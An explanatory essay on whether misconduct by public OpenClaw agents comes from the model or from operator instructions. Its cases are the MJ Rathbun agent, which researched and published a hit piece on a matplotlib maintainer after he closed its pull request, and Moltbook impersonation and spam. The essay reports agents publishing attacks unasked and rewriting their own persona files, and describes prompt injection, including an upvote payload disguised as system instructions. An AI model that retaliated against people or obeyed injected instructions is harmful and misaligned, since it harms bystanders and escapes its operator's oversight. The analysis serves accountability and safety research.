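# Whether public misconduct by AI agents comes from the model or from its operator's instructions

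## The parts of a public AI agent and who writes each

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it take actions such as sending email, posting on websites and running commands on a computer. It can keep going over many steps without a person approving each one. An agent's operator is the person or company that sets it up, configures it and can send it messages. Since early 2026, many private individuals have operated agents that have their own public accounts, and some of those agents have insulted people by name or flooded forums with spam. Outsiders rarely see the instructions behind a post, which are stored on the operator's machine, so they argue over whether the model went wrong or the operator told it to misbehave, though sometimes the answer is both or neither.

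The framework behind the best-known cases is OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to its operator's computer and messaging apps. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) trace its history in *ASTELD*. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot and gave it its present name at the end of January 2026. By late April, more than 360,000 users had starred (bookmarked) it on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It appealed to people in large part because they could install it without knowing how to program and talk to their agent over WhatsApp or Telegram. Presumably many of these non-programmers never opened its configuration files.

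### One wake-up, step by step

A language model produces text only when a program sends it text. So an agent that posts while its operator is asleep is responding to a message sent by a timer, which OpenClaw calls the heartbeat. In the July 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation, the default interval is thirty minutes, and the message begins "Read HEARTBEAT.md if it exists (workspace context). Follow it strictly." The program puts this message in the slot that normally holds a message from the user, so a "user" message in a log may have come from the timer rather than a person.

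HEARTBEAT.md is a plain-text checklist. The operator can write it, have the agent write it, or replace the wake-up message. If the file exists but is empty, the program skips the turn to save the cost of a model call. If the file doesn't exist, the turn runs and the model decides what to do.

The program then assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model receives. Most of it comes from files in a folder that OpenClaw calls the workspace. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* documentation, AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md holds persona, tone and boundaries, and MEMORY.md holds what the agent has kept from earlier sessions. MEMORY.md loads only in the agent's main private session, but heartbeats run in that session by default, so a heartbeat prompt normally includes the agent's memories. One optional setting loads only HEARTBEAT.md for heartbeat turns, which leaves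 out the persona file. Another runs heartbeat turns on a different model from the one that answers the operator's chats. With either setting on, an investigator who obtained the persona file and the name of the usual model could be examining the wrong file or the wrong model.

The next part is new material, such as emails, chat messages, comments and web pages. It goes into the same prompt as the operator's instructions, and strangers wrote most of it. Some of it contains instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) documents an example from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook's joining instructions have each agent add an entry to its own HEARTBEAT.md, which makes the agent fetch a file from Moltbook's server every thirty minutes and follow it. From then on, the people who run Moltbook write part of the prompt and can change it without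 the operator knowing. The hostile version is prompt injection, in which a stranger plants instructions in a web page or email, hoping the model will follow them.

The model then writes a request to use a tool, such as one to send an email or run a command. The program carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. This repeats until the model finishes with an ordinary reply. Under the July defaults, the reply that ends a heartbeat turn isn't sent to anyone, so an operator can learn of a public post hours later, or hear about it from the person it insulted.

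The agent may also write to its own files before the turn ends. In the laboratory deployment described in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), agents could modify every file in the workspace, including their own operating instructions. Whatever an agent writes there goes into the prompt at later wake-ups, so an edit on Monday can affect a post on Friday.

By late 2026, OpenClaw had replaced HEARTBEAT.md with ordinary scheduled jobs, as its *Heartbeat migration* explains, though a standard new installation still includes a check every thirty minutes. The upgrade archives the old file, so an operator may still be able to show what the agent's checklist contained before the upgrade.

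### Who writes what, and who can read it

| Part | Who writes it | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer, through training; the operator picks which model to run | Some developers publish their models; which one an agent ran on is often unknown |
| The OpenClaw program and its default files | The framework's authors | Yes |
| SOUL.md and AGENTS.md | The framework's authors, then the operator, then often the agent | Only if the operator publishes them |
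| HEARTBEAT.md or scheduled jobs | The operator or the agent, sometimes on a platform's instructions | Only if the operator publishes them |
| MEMORY.md and daily notes | Mostly the agent | Only if the operator publishes them |
| The operator's direct messages | The operator | No |
| Emails, web pages, other agents' posts | Strangers | Often, but not which of them the agent read |
| The public post | Usually the model | Yes |
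| The session log, a record of what went in and what came out | The program, automatically | No |

The right-hand column mostly results from design choices. OpenClaw advises operators to keep the workspace private, which is sensible because it may hold details of their lives. OpenClaw also stores session transcripts in a database on the operator's machine.

SOUL.md is the file that people look at first when an agent misbehaves. A new OpenClaw agent starts with the text of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*. The July 2026 edition opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and closes with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." A request that the agent tell the user about any change appears a few lines before the end. An OpenClaw agent had attacked Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, in a blog post. The opening and closing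 lines were already in the template in February 2026, when he quoted them in his account of the attack, which is listed in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

It can be hard to say who wrote an agent's persona file, which OpenClaw calls SOUL.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends editing the file if an agent sounds bland. OpenClaw also supplies a prompt for operators to paste into the chat, which tells the agent to rewrite its own SOUL.md with strong opinions and to "delete every rule that sounds corporate." If an operator pastes this in, OpenClaw's developers wrote the request, the operator sent it, and the model chose the words and decided which rules sounded corporate. *Autoreflection* (2026), an essay on agents as feedback loops, lists four possible revisers of such files: the agent, its subagents (helper agents that it starts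 itself), the human owner, and an attacker using prompt injection.

10a Labs takes a firmer position in *When Agents Talk* (2026). It holds that human-written configuration files determine an agent's core behaviour, an arrangement it calls "delegated agency", though it accepts that the platform and the model also have some influence. That seems right for an agent whose operator wrote a detailed persona and locked the file. It is less convincing as a general rule, because 10a Labs counts MEMORY.md among the human-written files, and the July 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* lets the agent edit MEMORY.md freely in its main session.

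The same template lists emails, tweets and public posts under the heading "Ask first". So if an agent with these default files publishes an attack that nobody requested, the model has probably failed to follow an instruction. If the rule is missing, somebody or something removed it. However, the template also allows the agent to "commit and push your own changes" without asking, which means uploading its edits to a shared code repository. If the agent's blog is stored in such a repository, pushing changes is how it publishes posts, so this permission could cover publishing one without asking.

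The defaults also change over time, so judging an act from February requires the February defaults. The late-2026 edition of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* lets the agent post anything the user asked for and requires it to ask first only about public actions the user did not request. The late-2026 *SOUL.md template* has a matching line about checking before public actions "nobody asked for".

### Two questions that public debate mixes

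OpenClaw now puts the boundary at whether a human asked. An act of misconduct is directed if a human asked for it, dictated it, or approved it beforehand, and undirected otherwise. A separate question is whether the model has a disposition to act this way, meaning that it tends to do so under many different instructions and in many settings. People arguing about an agent online confuse the two questions, usually by assuming that if an act was directed, the model has no disposition toward it.

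It doesn't. Suppose an operator has written a novel, the town librarian declines to stock it, and that night the operator's agent posts that she takes bribes. Each of these could be the story behind the post:

- The operator typed "post something that will ruin her". The same model also smears people after a refusal under most other instructions, mild ones included. A human asked, and the model tends to do it anyway.
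- The operator typed the same words, but under other instructions the model answers a refusal with a thank-you note. A human asked, and the model has no general tendency to smear.
- The operator was asleep and had given the agent an ordinary persona. Reruns with dozens of other ordinary personas produce the same sort of smear. Nobody asked, and the model tends to do it.
- The operator was asleep, but the persona file contains the line "never let a slight go unanswered". Without that line the smears stop. Nobody asked, and the model has no general tendency.

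The two questions also need different evidence. The operator's messages would settle whether a human asked for the behavior on one particular night. Whether the model is disposed to it depends on how often it happens, which even a full confession from the operator would not show. Measuring that requires running the model many times with varied instructions.

Shambaugh argued that it changes little whether a human prompted the attack on him, since the agent was willing to carry it out either way. He said ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites, but he reported no test of this. He is right that obeying harmful requests is also a tendency, but a model could easily have it without tending to attack people unasked.

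What people need to know about the cause of misconduct depends on what they can do about it. The person harmed mostly needs to know whether a human asked for it, because that bears on whom to hold responsible and whether the same person will do it again. A platform can take the post down without knowing the cause, but it needs to know whether a human asked in order to choose between closing one agent's account and banning its operator. The model's developer can change the training, so it needs to know whether the conduct came from the model. A safety researcher needs to know that too, and will also want to know how much the conduct changes when the instructions change.

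### From "post whatever you want" to dictated text

Whether a human prompted an agent's behavior is usually a matter of degree. An agent with no HEARTBEAT.md file gets the least direction, because a timer starts it and the model picks its own activity. The instruction "Post whatever you want" gives only slightly more direction.

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) used a standard wake-up message for some of their thirteen Moltbook agents: "Check your Moltbook heartbeat and engage per your SOUL.md personality." The researchers wrote that sentence once, and a scheduler sent each agent about 400 such messages in a week. Through these messages, the researchers told the agents to post in character but not what to post.

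Standing rules for a type of situation give the operator more control. Shambaugh imagines an operator who wrote in the soul file that the agent should retaliate if someone crosses it. The operator has more control still when they name the target in a request, then when they approve a draft, and the most when they dictate the text and the agent only uploads it.

An act is directed if the operator's request named the target. An act that follows from a retaliation rule is undirected, because the operator could not know when writing the rule whom the agent would target. Shambaugh groups the rule with direct prompting, which is reasonable for assigning blame, since anyone who writes such a rule can foresee the kind of harm, if not the victim. The distinction still helps in working out what happened, because the rule would be in a file and the request would be in the message log.

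Li and colleagues judge that OpenClaw's design permits up to level four on a five-level scale of autonomy, at which an agent breaks down a complex goal and carries it out from start to finish. Shapira and colleagues watched six agents for two weeks and found less autonomy in practice, with humans initiating most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used the heartbeat to pursue a goal on their own and kept asking for detailed instructions, even when their operators had told them to act autonomously. The timers were faulty for part of the study, which may explain some of this, but even after the repairs the researchers did not see agents organise their own work this way unless a human had spelled it out. These findings made it reasonable in early 2026 to suspect that a human had played some part in a strange post, though six agents in a laboratory are limited evidence about the thousands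 that strangers left running at home.

Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page from the Northeastern University group behind much of that study, makes the agents seem more independent, describing how they repaired their own email system at three in the morning without being asked. The page appears to be partly the agents' own work, which is a reason to discount it. In its introduction, an agent named Mira recounts cold-emailing everyone in the lab "before anyone told me to stop". Shapira and colleagues say they encouraged their agents to set up email accounts, but it is unclear from either source whether anyone suggested writing to the whole lab.

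## Listing the possible explanations: the matplotlib blog post

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh called itself MJ Rathbun and used a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. The incident is a good first case because Shambaugh listed the explanations he considered, with his odds and evidence for each. He published four posts about the attack in February 2026. The AI Incident Database links to all four under an incident dated 11 February, and lists both the deployer and the language model as "unknown".

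### What happened, in order

On Tuesday 10 February the agent opened a pull request, a proposed code change that a maintainer can accept or close. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a cached copy of the request, shows that the agent replaced one array function with a faster equivalent in a few places where it was safe. The equivalent ran 24% or 36% faster, depending on the case. The agent had copied both figures from the issue it was answering, the public note that described the problem. Shambaugh explains in his second post, *More Things Have Happened*, that he had found the speed-up, written the issue and run the benchmarks himself.

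He closed the request. The project requires a human in the loop for new code, and the maintainers had reserved this issue for beginners making a first contribution, so a solution from an agent defeated the issue's purpose. They later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to accept from anyone.

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, dated 11 February, and linked to it under the closed request. The post accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and called him insecure. The blogger DeepakNess thought its boldest claim was the complaint that matplotlib had welcomed a 25% improvement from Shambaugh but not "my 36%" from an AI. The 36% was Shambaugh's own measurement.

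A second post from the same date, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the steps of the episode, one under the heading "Counterattack", and gives the commands. The agent looked up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions with commands labelled "Research the target", wrote the attack, saved it to its blog's repository, and pushed it. OpenClaw's default rules let an agent push its own changes without asking. If this agent still had those rules, it did not need permission to publish the attack.

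By 12 February the agent had apologised in a third post, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", in which it promised to keep its responses about the work rather than the people. The attack stayed online, and Simon Willison, a developer who covered the story on his blog that day, noticed that the agent was still active in other projects.

Shambaugh had asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. The operator responded about six days after the attack, around 17 February, in an unsigned post on the agent's blog. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and they had switched it between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it did. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down. By 21 February, the agent's GitHub profile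 carried a notice that the agent would stop all activity, and the operator had deleted its virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

### Shambaugh's explanations and his odds

Shambaugh set out his final list in his fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*. He gives 75% to an undirected attack, in which the agent wrote and published the post while the operator neither requested, read nor approved it. His evidence is long:

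- The blog and the GitHub activity existed before the quarrel, and the agent did everything through GitHub's command-line tool, which agents are known to handle well.
- The pull request, the attack and the apology all fall within 59 hours of continuous activity.
- The research and the long posts came too fast for a person working by hand, and they contained invented facts.
- The posts read like AI prose, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and wanders. It also has curly apostrophes where the agent's posts have straight ones, as if someone had composed it in a word processor.
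- The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll, and nobody had much reason to expect that the post would spread.
- The operator denies having directed it.

He divides this 75% between two explanations without giving separate odds. In one (his 1-A), the operator wrote a combative persona file, more or less as later published, and the attack was a foreseeable result. Mistakes in several lines of the file look human, which supports this. In the other (1-B), the file gradually became combative as the agent edited it. Much of the file reads like AI prose, OpenClaw's default text encourages such edits, and the operator could not say when two of the most combative lines had appeared. The operator also said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh suspects a mixture, with a few lines from the operator and some additions by the agent.

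Shambaugh gives a 20% chance to an attack that the operator requested, or saw coming and approved. The operator is anonymous, waited six days to speak, apologised half-heartedly, could have invented the persona file, and could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours. The excitement about OpenClaw gave them a reason to pretend that the agent had acted alone. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story took off on the discussion site Hacker News. That would give the operator a profit motive, though Shambaugh thinks outsiders probably launched it.

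He gives the last 5% to the possibility that a human posing as an agent wrote the attack or manually prompted a chatbot to write it. He notes that no such attack had happened before, and cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. The lack of precedent is weak evidence for this explanation, because an agent obeying an order to smear someone in public would also have been new, as was nearly everything else about OpenClaw in its first weeks of popularity.

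Shambaugh moved a boundary between his categories from one post to another, which affects how much the 75% means. In his second post, he grouped an operator who wrote a retaliation rule into the persona file with a human who prompted the attack, but in his fourth, he put an operator who wrote a combative persona file under autonomous operation. Anyone who considers such a file an instruction would have to move an unknown share of the 75% to the category for attacks prompted by a human.

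The list also omits the possibility that a stranger used prompt injection on the agent. In a comment on the fourth post, a reader named Joe wondered whether something online had poisoned the persona file. Nobody has produced evidence of that from before 11 February, so its probability should be low, but the listed probabilities of 75, 20 and 5 percent already add up to 100. An investigator starting a new case would do well to reserve a few percentage points for explanations nobody has thought of.

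### What each piece of evidence can separate

Shambaugh groups his evidence under the explanation it favours. Sorting it by the question it helps to answer is more useful, because a fact can rule out one explanation without helping to decide among the others.

| Evidence | Agent or human author? | Undirected or directed? | Persona written or drifted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of activity, day and night | Strong, for an agent | Slight: a request takes seconds to type | None |
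| Speed of the research and writing | Against a person working unaided | None | None |
| AI-style prose | Against a person who typed the post | None | None |
| The operator's denial | Slight, for an agent | For undirected, if the operator is honest | None |
| The agent's comment that guidance came later | None | Slight, for undirected | None |
| Apology, no further attacks | None | Slight, against a troll | None |
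| Anonymity and six days of silence | None | Slight, for directed | None |
| Cryptocurrency named after the agent | None | Very slight, for directed | None |
| Human-looking mistakes in the persona file | None | None | For an operator who wrote it |
| AI-style lines that the operator cannot date | None | None | For drift |

The table has no strong evidence in its middle column, which is the one people argue about. Its best evidence is about whether an agent was involved at all.

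AI-style prose and speed are both evidence against a person having typed the attack, but neither shows whether an operator ordered it. An agent told to "write something nasty about him" would produce the same prose, just as quickly, as one that received no order. Neither rules out a human impostor, since Shambaugh's version of that explanation includes someone who prompts a chatbot and pastes the result.

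The account's 59-hour stretch of activity makes an impostor unlikely. After Shambaugh asked readers for help, Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, and Shambaugh published the results in *Forensics and More Fallout*. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared about 8 hours in. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but he thought the plot mostly showed when Americans were awake, because the agent was often responding to other people.

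At the time he called this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. He was more careful in an interview on 9 March (Weiss, 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*), where he said that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time but clearly not all of it, and that the attack took up only an hour or two of the 59 hours. His later reading is better. Eight hours after a Tuesday evening is the middle of the night or early morning, when a nearby operator would probably have been asleep, but one in another time zone could have been awake.

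Some of his other evidence is weaker than it looks. He counts it in the operator's favour that the persona file in their statement matches the one the agent published in a later post, but the operator controlled the machine and could have changed the file before either post went up. He also takes the attack staying online after the apology as a sign that no operator was around, but the operator says that the agent messaged them about the bad reception and that they answered. If so, they left the post up knowing that people were angry about it. Their answer may also have prompted the apology, in which case the apology is little evidence of what the agent would have done by itself.

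### The operator's statement

Much of the case for an undirected attack depends on what the operator wrote. The operator says they gave the agent one broad job, to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had it manage its own timers. They told it to blog often about its work and document its dealings on GitHub, so that they could read the blog instead of messages. Their own messages were a few words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

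If the operator's account is true, the operator had asked for much of what happened. The standing instruction called for a blog post on events like the closed pull request, but by this account nobody asked for the post to attack a named person.

Under OpenClaw's default rules, an agent asks before it posts in public. This operator's reply, "dont ask me", told the agent to stop asking, at least about responses, so a model that published without checking may have been following instructions. The attack still counts as undirected because the permission was general and didn't specify a target, but the operator had removed the step where a human would have seen the draft.

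The denial is three clauses run together without punctuation. The operator first says that they did not instruct the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile, then "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", and finally that they did not review the post before it went up.

Read literally, that is a confession, but a "not" is very probably missing. The clause stands between two denials, "or how to respond" would naturally follow a negative, and the literal reading conflicts with the messages the operator quotes just before it. The AI Incident Database has the same wording, but it copied Shambaugh's post, so we can't tell from it whether the operator made the slip or Shambaugh made it when quoting them. Shambaugh's summary and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* both omit the middle clause, so the problem isn't visible in either. Anyone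 who relies on the denial should quote that clause as it stands and say that they are reading a "not" into it.

Even with the "not" restored, this account comes from an anonymous person who has every reason to play down their part. A GitHub comment by the agent, which Shambaugh quotes, supports it slightly. The agent wrote that its guidance to work things out with maintainers and not "waste tokens arguing" came after the matplotlib incident. That matches the operator's account of the timing but not quite of the content, because the operator claims to have said only that the agent should act more professionally, adding "That was it." The agent may have paraphrased, or the operator may have left out a message. The agent also confuses itself with its operator in the comment, and Shambaugh advises against relying on it much.

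### Updating the odds

Shambaugh's numbers are a judgement, and he shows no calculation behind them. They can still serve as a starting point for weighing new evidence. To update them, a reader multiplies each explanation's probability by how likely the new evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose someone produces a private chat from the night of 10 February in which the operator rages about matplotlib. An operator who ignored the agent could also have written it, but assume the chat is twice as likely to exist if a human directed or wrote the attack. The 75 stays the same, the 20 becomes 40 and the 5 becomes 10. Dividing each by their total, 125, gives 60%, 32% and 8%. An undirected attack is still the most likely explanation. Its probability would fall to 50% if the chat were three times as likely under human involvement.

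Suppose the new evidence proves only that an agent wrote the text. The 5% disappears, and the remaining 95 points rescale to about 79% undirected and 21% directed. The undirected explanation gains four points, but it is still 3.75 times as likely as the directed one. Proof that software wrote a post doesn't help us choose between these two explanations, though it is easy to feel that it strengthens the case for an agent acting alone.

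Multiplying also requires each new item to be independent of the earlier ones, but the denial, the persona file and the description of short, hands-off messages all came from the same anonymous person. If that person lied about one of them, the other two lose most of their value as evidence, so the three together should count for little more than a single item.

How far to trust the 75% depends mostly on the operator's credibility. Shambaugh told Weiss in March that he found the operator's account "more probable than not", which is much looser than 75% and seems about right for evidence of this kind. Without the operator's statement, it is certain that the agent was running, but not that the instruction existed. The general observation from early 2026 was that agents rarely started ambitious projects unless a human had spelled them out, but a retaliatory blog post is not very ambitious for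 an agent that already blogs.

### What none of this evidence tests

All these items bear on who wrote the attack, who asked for it, or how the persona file came to be. None of them tests whether the model is disposed to attack people who turn it down.

A full log might confirm the operator's denial or prove that the operator dictated the attack, but either way it would cover only one model with one persona on one night. People heard of this case because of how it ended. If a thousand other agents had had their code rejected that week and moved on, nobody would have written about them, so this case can't show how often agents respond to rejection with an attack.

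The agent's later behaviour is the closest thing to a test. It kept submitting code to other projects for days, presumably with some refusals, and attacked nobody else. Shambaugh uses this as evidence against the troll explanation, but it is also weak evidence that the behaviour was not a fixed habit. It is weak because the operator had told the agent to be more professional, and by then the agent had probably read a great deal of criticism of its post and may have kept some of it in its memory files.

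Outsiders also don't know which model to test. The operator switched between several and named none in the parts of the statement that Shambaugh quotes, so the attack could have come from any of them.

### Three ways to read the case

Shambaugh opens each post with a summary that describes the attack as a first-of-its-kind example of "misaligned AI behavior in the wild". An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something its makers or users did not want. Schneier (2026) shared the summary on his security blog in *Malicious AI*, adding only the word "Interesting". In the first comment on that post, Daniel Feenberg objects that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

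Feenberg is right that Shambaugh's summary states as fact something he later gave a 75% probability. If the attack was undirected, the label "misaligned" is partly justified, because the operator says they wanted bug fixes and the result was a scandal. But the label also suggests a fault in the model, and one night of behavior from an unknown model can't establish that. Shambaugh was milder later, when he told Weiss that the agent had not strayed that far, given how opinionated its persona was and how many people online lash out in the same way.

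Several people suspected that a human was behind the attack. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied a Developer by Blogging About Him* points to an earlier entry on the agent's blog, titled "Today's Topic", that looks like a template for someone or something to fill in. The operator later said they had told the agent to blog frequently, which is an innocent explanation for the template. The template shows that regular posting was part of the set-up, but not who chose the topic on 11 February. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but added that an operator could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control.

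The most developed version comes from a reader named Évelyne, in a comment under Shambaugh's fourth post. She imagines an operator who enjoyed playing a character they had built, and who found the game more absorbing when the character sent code to real projects. In her scenario, a maintainer then rejected the character because it was an AI. This hurt the operator, who identified with the character and retaliated in its name. She thinks the attack differs too much in tone from the rest of the blog, and departs too far from the persona file, for the agent to have written it unaided. She adds that, in her experience, Claude Opus loses track of much simpler stories.

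Her evidence is thin. An undirected attack would also involve a change of tone just after a refusal, and nobody has shown that the agent was running on Claude Opus that night. Her theory still shows a weakness in Shambaugh's list. His arguments against a directed attack mostly count against a troll or a publicity seeker: the agent apologised, it did not attack again, and nobody could have expected the post to go viral. A person with hurt feelings doesn't need an audience and may well be sorry the next day, so these points should lower the odds of a directed attack by less than Shambaugh seems to allow. The probability should probably be above 20%, though whether it is 25% or 30% is guesswork.

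Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario doesn't matter. He took this view in his second post, where he called the choice between bad actors and badly supervised agents "a distinction with little difference", and still held it in the March interview. He argues that the attack, however it came about, shows that personal harassment has become easy to produce, hard to trace and effective. Both threats can also exist at once, and if an agent can drift into writing such a post, someone who wants one can easily get it. He accepts that the degree of autonomy interests safety researchers, but thinks it changes nothing for everyone else.

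### Whether the distinction matters

For some purposes he is right. The damage to a reputation is the same whether the agent or its operator had the idea. He estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog, and those readers were reacting to the text. He wants ways to identify agents, liability for operators, and a duty on platforms to enforce both, and these policies would also help in either case.

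As the victim, though, he had more use for the distinction than he admits. *Forensics and More Fallout* explains that the attack did not frighten him because he had already worked out that an agent wrote it, so he knew the rant did not come from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him physically. That reassurance depends on which explanation is true. If the operator ordered the attack, an angry person was behind it. The next target of such a post may know nothing about agents, and will first want to know whether a person ordered it.

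The remedy also depends on the scenario. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent went quiet. That is a good solution if the agent was acting by itself, but someone who had used it deliberately could quickly start another under a new name. The law might also treat an operator who ordered the post differently from one who never read it, although Shambaugh, who had called the post defamatory in February, later told Weiss that he did not consider it libellous. Shambaugh also treated the scenario as important when he asked whoever ran the agent to come forward because "we need to see the history of its SOUL.md document".

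His claim is more clearly wrong for the model's developer, because each explanation calls for different work. If the operator requested the attack, the developer should train the model to refuse requests to smear private individuals. If a combative persona produced it, the developer should train the model not to harm people for the sake of playing a persona. If the persona drifted, part of the problem is that the agent could rewrite its own character without review, which the makers of OpenClaw can change more easily than the model's developer can. If a person wrote the post by hand, the developer has nothing to fix.

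A developer who picked the wrong explanation could also run the wrong test and be falsely reassured. The obvious test is to ask the model to write a hit piece about a named volunteer and see whether it refuses. A model that refuses every such request could still publish a hit piece after a rejection if it acts without instructions, because there is no request to refuse.

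## Checking whether an agent wrote the post: Moltbook

Shambaugh put the chance of a human impostor at 5%, and the agent's 59 hours of activity supported that estimate. An impostor is much more plausible on Moltbook, where a person could post under an agent's name with a single command. Anyone judging a Moltbook post has to check that it existed and that an agent wrote it before asking what it shows about a model.

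### What went viral

Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. According to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* (2026), he had told his agent, Clawd Clawderberg, to create a social network just for bots. The site looks like Reddit, with communities called submolts. People can read it, but its rules allow only agents to post, comment and vote.

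Within days, screenshots of Moltbook posts were all over X. One agent wrote that it couldn't tell whether it was experiencing or simulating experiencing. Another founded Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion with prophets and scripture. The Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops* quotes a complaint that humans used agents as slaves, from a thread titled "The AI Manifesto: Total Purge". Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes a thread in which an agent had noticed that humans were taking screenshots, and others proposed a language that only agents would understand. The New York Post said that bots were plotting humanity's downfall.

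The site was duller than the screenshots of it. When the blogger Scott Alexander looked through it for Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the most upvoted post was an account of a routine coding task.

### Whether the post existed

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. 9to5Mac quotes him as finding that two led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that doesn't exist.

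The last finding settles its case, since there is no conduct to explain. The other two cases are less clear. A link to someone who sells a messaging app shows a motive, but that person could have typed the post, told an agent to write it, or had an agent whose memory files were full of material about the app. Stewart left this open when he told The Verge, in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, that humans seemed to have written or at least directed some of the viral posts.

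Alexander may have come across one of the same accounts. An agent named Eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, and its own operator had built the app it preferred. Alexander called this excessive loyalty more than rebellion, perhaps with the operator controlling the agent directly at times. Fortune (2026) gives an innocent explanation for such posts, which is that the models learned from sites like Reddit, where people constantly ask to move a conversation into private messages.

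Stewart chose his three screenshots because they had spread furthest, and all were on one topic, so they can't show what share of Moltbook was fake. His method is still a good first check: finding the original post, opening the agent's profile, looking up the owner's X account named there, and seeing what the owner sells.

The ownership check can also fail. An account called "Grok" posted a tender message about Elon Musk, and Moltbook listed it as verified by the real Grok account on X. Alexander's second Astral Codex Ten post, *Moltbook*, reports that a person later admitted to arranging this through an "exploit". Alexander guesses that asking Grok on X to repeat a verification phrase would have been enough.

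### How a person could post as an agent

Moltbook has no button for posting. Software sends the title and text to the site's programming interface, along with a secret key that identifies the account. An agent normally sends this request, but anyone with the key can send an identical one by hand. Engadget mentions that a Wired reporter, with some help from ChatGPT, found it fairly easy to pose as a bot.

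A real agent can also upload a text because a person told it to. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* describes a user who published screenshots of himself directing his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity".

In Moltbook's first days, people could also post as somebody else's agent. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, explains how. Moltbook's public web page contained a key to its database. That is normal for the hosting service it used, provided the site's owner switches on rules that limit what each visitor can read and change, but nobody had switched them on. Wiz could read 35,000 email addresses, some 4,000 private conversations and 1.5 million posting keys, and could have used any of those keys to post as the agent it belonged to. Wiz could also edit existing posts, and did so once as a test.

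Jameson O'Reilly, another security researcher, independently found the same flaw. 404 Media first reported his finding, warning that anyone could take control of the site's agents and post whatever they wanted. Its reporters confirmed for themselves that the keys were accessible, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*.

The reliability of a post depends partly on its date. Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook cut off access to the keys at 23:29 and blocked the editing of posts at 00:44 on 1 February. A post from before then could contain words that its account's owner and agent never saw. Later posts are more reliable, but Wiz's timeline includes no replacement of the exposed keys, so a copied key may have kept working. Wiz names no viral post that an intruder wrote, and there is no reason to assume that the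 security hole explains any of the famous screenshots.

Wiz also found that the 1.5 million registered agents had only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. It concluded that Moltbook was largely humans operating fleets of bots. The average is misleading because Moltbook did not limit registrations, and Gal Nagli of Wiz claimed that his own agent had registered hundreds of thousands of accounts, according to NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* Most accounts never posted. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs counted about 39,500 accounts with at least one post by 13 February, fewer than three for each of Wiz's 17,000 owners. Neither figure shows who wrote the posts.

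O'Reilly told The Verge that authorship is "close to impossible to measure" because the site can detect only what arrives through its interface, not what produced it.

### The spam campaigns of 31 January

10a Labs found two spam campaigns in its data that are the clearest cases of automated posting with no sign of an agent's judgement. Both ran on 31 January from accounts named Hackerclaw and thehackerman, and together they produced 7,179 posts.

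The first campaign began with a single post at 04:24 UTC, apparently a test. It then published 199 posts within a minute at 15:49 and another 4,999 within a minute at 16:06. These posts offered "Karma for Karma" (upvotes in exchange for upvotes) and included the slogans "AI Agents United" and "No more humans". The second campaign's 1,884 posts contained a friendly greeting and a prompt injection, disguised as hidden system instructions, that told any agent reading it to upvote and follow.

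10a Labs thinks a single operator probably controlled both accounts. It also presents the campaigns as humans getting past Moltbook's agent verification, but by its own dates there was no verification test on 31 January. The test is a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out humans instead of machines, and 10a Labs says it arrived in early February. The test might not have helped much anyway, since a person can solve the puzzle by hand or paste it into a chatbot.

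Nearly 5,000 copies of a message in one minute must come from a script. A human probably ran it, though agents can write and run scripts too, as Nagli's did when it registered accounts. The database was probably still open at the time, so somebody other than the accounts' owner could have posted the copies.

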